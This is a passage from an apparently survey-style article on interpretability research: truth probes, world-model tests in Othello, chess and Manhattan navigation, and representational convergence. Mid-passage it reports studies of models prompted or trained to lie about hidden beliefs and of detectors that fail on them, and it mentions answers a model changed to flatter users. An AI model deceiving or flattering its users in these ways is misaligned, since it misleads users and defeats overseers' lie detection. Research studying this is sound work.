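−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits on the last token. That is a full bit when half of the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

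The network first memorized the facts, and a linear separation between true and false texts emerged more slowly. The separation arises because the network recalls the attribute it learned for the first subject and compares it with the one in the text. If they match, parts of their vectors cancel and leave a shorter vector. A standard step called layer normalization then rescales this vector, which enlarges what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. This order, with memorization first, would fit a truth direction that is clearer in models that have learned more facts.

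The evidence from real text is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% against 0.044%). But that label marks events that an article reports as not having happened, so accurate articles also contain such events. In the small network, "true" means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject, so a misconception that most people repeat would count as true.

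### Negation and the number of directions

In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on plain statements can fail on negated ones, as in the toy example. Vicidomini (2026) reports another case in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, a direction derived from plain facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain facts but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it usually scored false negations higher than true ones. A direction derived from both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negations.

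*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains such failures with two directions. One tracks truth in every statement, and the other tracks truth in plain statements but reverses in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements picks up a mixture of the two. The paper's detector fits the two directions separately. According to a summary of the paper, it classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The paper reports the same two-dimensional pattern in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

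Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suggest that the problem shrinks in more capable models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted the topics on which the probes separated true from false negated statements better than chance. The count was 0 for Llama 2 7B, 4 for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, 5 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 6 for its post-trained version. A model's lack of information about a topic can't easily explain a probe score far below chance, since it would lead to a score around 0.5. But the bar for success is low, because any AUROC above 0.5 counts.

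The choice of layer may explain part of the trend. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, while probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Layer 12, which both Bürger's team and Bao's used for this model, is in the middle of this change. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. A small model may therefore reach the same abstraction as a large one, but in a layer that the earlier studies didn't test.

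Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found more than two directions. In *From Directions to Cones*, they asked models whether simple statements were true and searched for sets of perpendicular directions, each of which controlled the answer. They then removed random mixtures of these directions and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Model | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
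|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 98.6% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 100% | 53.7% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |

Larger models evidently have more directions that can flip the answer, but it is less clear that these directions represent truth. The correct reply to a true statement was always "Yes", and the search rewarded directions for switching the reply between "Yes" and "No", so it could have found several ways to control the word "Yes".

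Vicidomini measures how much a single direction misses compared with a probe that can use all the activations, and argues that within a model family this gap narrows as models know more facts. The paper's figures for 14 small models only partly support this. The gap narrowed from 0.141 to 0.118 between two Llama models but widened slightly between two Granite models, even though the larger one knew more facts.

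### Finding a direction without labels

All these probes learn from statements that people have marked as true or false. That is a problem if we want to learn what a model knows about questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search to address this.

The method turns each question into two statements, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and looks for a direction that gives them sensible probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋. It minimizes

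(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the method from always answering 50%, which would satisfy the first term perfectly. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Nobody has to supply the right answers.

The weakness is that properties other than truth also have this structure. Suppose every question comes with a remark from a reader, Alice, saying whether she thinks the answer is yes or no. A direction that tracks whether a statement agrees with Alice also gives probabilities that add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is the wording "Yes" or "No", and then in effect relies on the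 next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) is an earlier critique of the method.

Contrast-consistent search has a mixed record. Marks and Tegmark found that, when given statements paired with their opposites, it transferred about as well as other methods in the larger LLaMA-2 models. In the realistic lie scenarios from *Truth is Universal*, it was right only 73% of the time.

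### True, likely or commonly believed

A truth probe might respond to how probable a sentence is, since true sentences about well-known facts are usually more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this with probes trained on likely and unlikely text. These probes did well on Spanish vocabulary, where probability and truth had a correlation of 0.95 in the largest model, but worse than chance on sets where false statements were more probable than true ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Truth probes therefore detect something beyond the probability of the text.

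That doesn't rule out the possibility that the probes detect common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate the two, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. A better test would use misconceptions, and probes may do worse on them. Vicidomini's direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.795 on ordinary facts and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, though a model that small probably knows fewer of the TruthfulQA answers.

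Probes also transfer less well as statements take more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple facts handled negations and pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes also transferred poorly in arithmetic when the researchers added a second and third operation. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" changed the probe's direction for simple facts almost completely in many layers.

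Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model can have a general truth direction even when probes fail to transfer. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance on answers that the model had changed to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement did well on every kind, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed. But the model may not use this direction much, because adding it to the activations slightly worsened the model's answers, while adding directions specific to one subject improved them.

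Model size made no visible difference in the hardest case, detecting these flattering answers. Before post-training, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After post-training, the AUROC fell to 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one.

### Controlling for what each model knows

Larger models know more facts, and this alone can make their truth probes look better. For example, the method in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 solved questions to find small components of the network that are most active, or least active, on the right answer. These components then vote on new questions. On ten multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and truthfulness, the method's average accuracy rose from 70.3% in Gemma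 2 2B to 78.4% in Gemma 2 9B, and from 66.0% in Llama 2 7B to 70.2% in Llama 2 13B. The accuracy of picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability rose by less than three points in both families.

The Gemma result could arise even if both models represented what they know equally well, because the larger model may know more. Suppose a detector is always right on two-choice questions whose answers the model knows and guesses on the rest. If a small model knows 40% of the answers, the detector scores 40 + 30 = 70%. If a larger model knows 56%, the detector scores 56 + 22 = 78%. The selected components also did worse on tests other than the one used to select them, which suggests that some of them track features of that test.

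One control is to test each model only on facts it has been shown to know. Marks and Tegmark came close by choosing facts so simple that their models very likely knew them. Vicidomini measured knowledge directly by having each model complete 200 factual sentences. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters completed 28%, 32% and 38% correctly. The AUROC of the truth direction also rose, from 0.705 to 0.792 to 0.831, as we would expect if knowledge drives the trend. But knowledge isn't the whole explanation, because post-training raised the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B from 0.777 to 0.876 while the share of sentences it completed correctly fell slightly.

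Two other controls guard against errors in the method. Bao and colleagues repeated their probing on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random parameters, and the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves. Vicidomini found that the final full stop also matters. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, and a probe may learn to recognize particular words instead of the model's judgment of them.

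### Facts that a model holds but does not state

A probe can also reveal facts that a model fails to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it never appeared. To measure knowledge, they paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They compared scores from the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, which they trained mostly on questions that the model could answer.

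One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probability of producing each answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, the right answer scored higher in five pairs, and with the probe it scored higher in all eight. Across all the models and questions, the probe measured about 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

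A badly placed cut-off explained the gap for the YES-or-NO model that Villuri and colleagues tested, but it can't explain this one, because the measure compares rankings. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, for people as well as models, so this isn't quite the same as knowing the answer and withholding it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, though it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

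The three models were about the same size, so the study can't show whether hidden knowledge grows or shrinks with scale. Llama's smaller gap suggests that the amount of hidden knowledge depends on training.

### How far the tested models are from the frontier

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model has 3 billion parameters in Vicidomini's study, 9 billion in Gekhman's, 14 billion in Yu's, and 70 billion in the studies by Marks and Tegmark, Bao and colleagues, and Ying and colleagues. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 23 times as many parameters as the 70-billion models, and the leading closed models are probably of a similar size or larger. Outside researchers generally can't probe the closed models because their developers don't share the activations.

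Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, went furthest in scale, testing 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney prompted the models to lie and tested four lie detectors, two of which were probes. All four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only the fourth detector, which evaluates the model's written reasoning, still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (0.5 is chance). That figure is partly a result of the study's design, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. The improvement with capability is the best evidence that the trend continues beyond 70 billion parameters, but the probes' poor results on the trained models suggest that they may be detecting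 signs of having been told to lie rather than what the model believes.

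## Testing whether a model has learned how a domain works

Truth probes test one statement at a time. A model could represent thousands of facts about chess as true and still fail to track where the pieces stand after 20 moves. To follow a game, it needs a world model, an internal representation of a domain's current state and how that state changes.

Good predictions don't guarantee that a model has learned how a domain works. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found patterns that predicted where the planets would appear, and Isaac Newton later found a law of gravitation that also covers cannonballs and tides. A test of planetary positions alone would hardly distinguish Kepler's patterns from Newton's law. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, makes this comparison in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025).

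Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, ignoring the game so far, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data was 20 million random legal games, each given as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers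 then picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it. The rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorized games.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, which had an extra layer, was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed a network with random parameters. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes do work if they are trained to read whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no single direction in the activations can capture the combination.

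A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activations. In 1,000 positions, they changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 if the network had kept its original predictions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the network's predictions closely matched the legal moves even on boards that could not have appeared in its training data.

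### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a similar structure in general language models. They ran tens of thousands of names, such as "Fenway Park", through the LLaMA-2 models and trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of a place, the date a person died, or the date of an artwork or headline. The table shows the probes' R² on held-out names.

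| What the probe predicts | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

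Results improve with model size in every row. New York has the most obscure places and one of the largest gains, which resembles the long-tail pattern in factual recall. The larger model may have the same kind of map with more places on it.

A probe can also learn some of the geography from its own training answers. If a model represents only which country a place is in, the probe can still learn where each country lies. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, where 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Model size made no clear difference, with errors of 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 from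 the smallest model to the largest.

The models do use some of this information. The researchers set the activity of a single neuron in the smallest model to a fixed value, and this changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. But as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, a map of fixed locations is only one part of a world model, because it doesn't represent how things move.

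### Two routes to the same corner

The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues uses only a model's outputs to test how it handles change. The test relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a system, what can happen next depends only on the current state, so two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. Two different states must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only several steps later.

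Suppose a town has six intersections. A, B and C run from west to east, with D, E and F directly south of them. Two-way streets join all neighbouring intersections except C and F. Every trip starts at A.

The routes "east, south" and "south, east" both end at E, where a driver can go north, west or east. A model that allows all three turns after the first route but only north and west after the second is treating one corner as two. Its top-ranked turn could still be legal both times, so it could pass a test of legal moves. The compression test checks for this error. Its score is the share of pairs of routes ending at the same corner after which the model allows the same continuations.

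The distinction test checks for the opposite error. "East, east" ends at C and "south, east, east" ends at F. West is the only legal turn at both, so telling them apart takes two turns. "West, south" is legal from C but not from F, and a model that allows "west, south" after both routes has merged the two corners. Distinction recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. A model that allowed the same continuations everywhere would score 1 on compression and 0 on distinction recall, so a good world model has to do well on both.

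### A map of Manhattan that fails at the first detour

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on driving directions in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to mimic traffic, and a third from random wandering.

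They then tested the network with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The last four columns show the percentage of valid routes at different detour rates.

| Training routes | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
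| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The two networks trained on shortest routes failed both of the new tests and broke down after detours, although, by two other measures, they seemed to have learned the map. All three networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

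The breakdown is worse than the table suggests. Shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a 40-turn trip has no detours about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). The first network succeeded on 69% of trips, roughly what we would expect if one detour almost always ruined the trip.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Even the network trained on random routes implied streets that pointed in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at this network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so random mistakes alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

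They found a similar gap in existing language models, using logic puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually accepted different further clues for each set, so its compression score was only 0.21. Compression rose from 0.18 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.25 in the 70-billion version, and distinction recall rose from 0.23 to 0.57. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, recall rose from 0.18 to 0.56, but compression fell from 0.33 to 0.21. The more capable models were better at telling situations apart, but not clearly better at recognizing when two descriptions matched the same situation.

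### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the comparison of Kepler with Newton. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of positions over time. Its predictions of new orbits had an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained it a little further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick up the new task easily and apply one law everywhere. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), depended on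 a mass, *m*₁, but not on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

One objection is that orbits don't contain all the information needed to calculate the force. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, just as heavy and light objects fall equally fast, so its positions can't reveal that mass. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the extra training, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network still didn't find the law. The failure seems real, although training on orbit prediction did little to encourage the network to represent force.

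The same study suggests that such networks represent only enough of the board to choose a next move. The researchers trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, and even the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. This partial representation was still useful for other tasks. After further training to judge which player had more discs, a network that had learned from moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

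A small test of general language models had similar results. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and most of their predictions for the rest were poor. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and they have certainly read Newton's law many times, so the test measured whether they recognized when to apply it.

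### A chess opponent that looks for mistakes

Random tests can miss rare failures, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used an opponent designed to make chess networks break the rules. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on different sets of games and with different training objectives. On test games, the networks trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

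The opponent always plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. All 24 networks were vulnerable to it. One of the most robust, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in a little under 40% of games that began with familiar openings. The rate rose to 67% when games began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86% with 60. Balogh and Jelasity think that networks trained on good games look reliable because they choose moves that lead to positions like those in their training data.

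Larger training sets reliably made the networks harder to trick. But many of them failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. A game's length shouldn't affect a network that represents only the position on the board.

Board probes also seemed to have little connection with the networks' moves. When an opponent that tried to confuse the probe led a well-trained network into an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. This seems to contradict the editing experiment on Othello-GPT, but the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a network may already have switched from tracking the board to choosing a move, while Li and colleagues edited activations from the middle layers onward.

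### Simulating a household, a laboratory and a shop

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models simulate five text environments. The model reads the interaction so far and a new action, such as opening a drawer, and has to predict the environment's next message. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the real message exactly. The researchers gave the first three models three examples in the prompt and trained Qwen2.5-7B on tens of thousands of interactions.

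| Environment | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 63.8 | 67.1 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| Science experiments | 56.3 | 49.4 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| Text adventures | 11.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| Online shop | 61.9 | 65.9 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| Software tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

Training on the environment mattered far more than general capability. Exact matching also penalizes a model for describing the right outcome in different words. This may be why GPT-5, without examples, matched only 13.1% of the science messages, compared with 40.7% for GPT-4o mini.

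Among the trained models, the benefit of greater size and more data depended on the environment. In the household, science and adventure environments, which follow fixed rules, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well as larger ones, and accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 training interactions. In the shop and with software tools, accuracy kept rising with model size. With more data, accuracy levelled off at about 70,000 interactions in the shop and was still improving at 160,000 with the tools.

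The researchers also checked whether long series of actions that succeeded in the simulation also succeeded in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. For the trained Qwen model, the average ratio was between 0.91 and 0.96 in the three rule-bound environments and 0.67 in the shop, where the simulator had to invent search results. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, from 0.56 to nearly 1.

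The household simulator still worked with new layouts and kinds of room, which is good evidence that it had learned more than particular houses. But for the household and science tasks, the researchers gave the simulator a full description of the starting state, including things an agent couldn't see, so it had to track changes but didn't have to work out what was hidden. It was also less reliable with weak agents, whose odd choices were rare in its training data. In the science environment, adding interactions from several agents to that data raised the ratio for GPT-4o mini from 0.49 to 0.81.

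### Whether scale replaces shortcuts with one model

Critics of the world-model interpretation argue that these networks rely on many separate shortcuts. Two 2024 studies cited by Vafa and colleagues describe "bags of heuristics", one in an Othello network and the other in a model doing arithmetic. An Othello heuristic might be that if the opponent has just played next to a certain disc, that disc is probably now theirs. Thousands of such rules together could get nearly every square right. A probe could then read the board, and editing that board would still change the moves, because later layers would use whatever board the rules produced. The Othello-GPT results are therefore compatible with both views, since they show that the network uses a board but not that it works the board out by one general method.

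This makes it hard to tell from ordinary scores whether scale helps. A larger network can store more rules for rarer cases, so its accuracy would rise whether or not the rules merged into one. Testing on unfamiliar cases is more informative, but few studies have done this with networks that differ only in size. The chess networks, for example, all had the same number of parameters.

The Manhattan experiment offers a rough comparison between a larger and a smaller network. The network trained on routes with traffic had 1.5 billion parameters and 1.7 billion tokens of data, while the one trained on plain shortest routes had 89 million parameters and 120 million tokens. The larger network did no better on compression, scoring 0.05 against the smaller one's 0.10. A third network, trained on random routes, also had 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.50. It had seen nearly three times as much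 data as the traffic network, but the kind of data probably mattered more. Random routes reach the same corner in many ways and leave it by every exit, including wrong turns that shortest routes never take.

Vafa and colleagues saw the same difference in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. The evidence so far suggests that varied training data improves coherence more than size alone. A network seems to represent as much of the domain as its training requires, and predicting shortest routes requires little more than knowing the usual way. Large language models are trained on far more varied material, including a large share of the internet, so they may do better, but results from small networks can't show whether they do.

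### Tests on frontier models

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even quite small models can do some tracking of changes to people and objects in natural stories. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests harder cases with long lists of changes to variables, at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a variable never changes after it receives a value. At the second, later instructions overwrite the value, as in "set *x* to 7", so the answer is in the last instruction that mentions *x*. At the third, instructions change a variable relative to its current value, as in "add 5 to *x*", so the answer depends on every such instruction. At the hardest level, variables swap values, so the number that ends up in *x* may have started in any of them.

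Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance as the lists grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A short program could solve any of these problems, so the difficulty is in following the changes without one.

Making models larger may not be enough to fix this. Size was one of the main influences on accuracy in the study's open models, along with length and difficulty, but even models with 7 billion parameters did no better than chance on swaps at any length. Design also matters. Transformers are the standard design for language models, but small ones couldn't fully learn swaps even when the researchers trained them only on this kind of problem. A recurrent model, which updates a running memory as it reads, learned swaps perfectly at the lengths it had trained on, but not at much greater ones.

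The researchers also wrote the same problems in several formats. The open models did much better when the problems were written in the style of a well-known benchmark than when they were written as instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells. A single general method for tracking state would work about equally well in both formats, so the models seem more likely to be using a collection of shortcuts.

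Frontier models can also write a world model as explicit states and rules that a computer can run. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five models do this for games with a known correct structure. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran properly, but only 28 matched the correct structure exactly. The main error was adding structure that the games didn't have, most clearly in Claude Opus 5's attempts.

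Capability made more difference on open-ended situations. All 27 attempts by Claude Opus 5 and all 27 by GPT-5.6 Sol ran properly, compared with 16 or 17 for each of the other three models. But Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol often built different kinds of world. In one set of 11 cases, Claude included chance events in ten and GPT-5.6 Sol included them in one.

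## Testing whether different models' representations grow alike

Two models that write down different world models for the same situation might still represent it similarly inside. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even between a model trained only on images and one trained only on text. It conjectures that all of these models are approaching one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects, which correspond here to images and text.

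Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations grow alike. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer ways there are to do them all. A larger model is more likely to reach the best solution. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. If the hypothesis is right, larger models should hallucinate less, provided their training data are varied and informative enough. Researchers could then track progress toward an accurate picture of the world by measuring how alike models become, without needing an answer key.

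Huh and colleagues prove a version of the claim for an idealised case in which every image corresponds to exactly one text and neither loses any information. They acknowledge that real data don't meet these conditions, because a caption can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

### Similarity measured on four items

We can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions, and the same position in each model's list of activations means different things. Researchers instead give both models the same items and compare how each model arranges them. For an image model and a text model, an item is a picture with its caption. In this invented example, each model represents an item by a single number.

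| Item | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 5 | 7 |
| Truck | 7 | 5 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over the items. In both models, the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and truck, so the overlap at *k* = 1 is 1, the maximum.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also takes account of the distances. We first subtract each model's average, which leaves −3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 3.5 for the image model and −1.5, −3.5, 3.5 and 1.5 for the text model. With one number per item, the formula is

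CKA = (Σ *xy*)² / (Σ *x*² × Σ *y*²) = 21² / (29 × 29) ≈ 0.52.

Real models have thousands of numbers per item, so the numerator adds up the squared sums for every pairing of a dimension in one model with a dimension in the other. The score here is well below 1 because the overall arrangement of the items differs between the models. The dog is 3 away from the car in the image model and 7 away in the text model.

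### How similar images and text become

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, they also measured the average share of each item's 10 nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

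Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that most of this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available. Among millions, its nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car in the same pose, while in the text model it may be a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between the image and text models' 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. When *k* grew in proportion to the set, the overlap between images and text was stable. The image and text models evidently agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

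Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The captions may be partly responsible. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) correlated the MMLU scores of 21 language models with each model's neighbour overlap with a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the trend seems to depend more on the captions' quality than on their length. Scores on school mathematics did not correlate significantly with overlap. Even with good captions, the overlap between a vision model and a language model was a little above 0.3 for the best pairs, compared with about 0.5 for two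 models of the same kind.

### Comparing scores with a shuffled baseline

Unrelated representations can also get high similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated how high by shuffling one model's items, so that each image was paired with a random caption, and recalculating the score.

In the four-item example, shuffling gives an average of one third for both measures. For neighbour overlap, the average is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, regardless of the models. For CKA, the average rises with the number of dimensions a model spreads its items across. With three dimensions, a model could place the cat, dog, car and truck all equally far apart. If both models did this, CKA would be 1 however we paired the items. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so their CKA can rise even if their representations are no more alike.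 They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, so larger models have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled many times, took the highest score over all layers each time, and set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

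or zero if the score is below the threshold. Across 204 pairs of a vision and a language model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" revision, named after Plato's student, in which models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

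### Whether the correction removes a real trend

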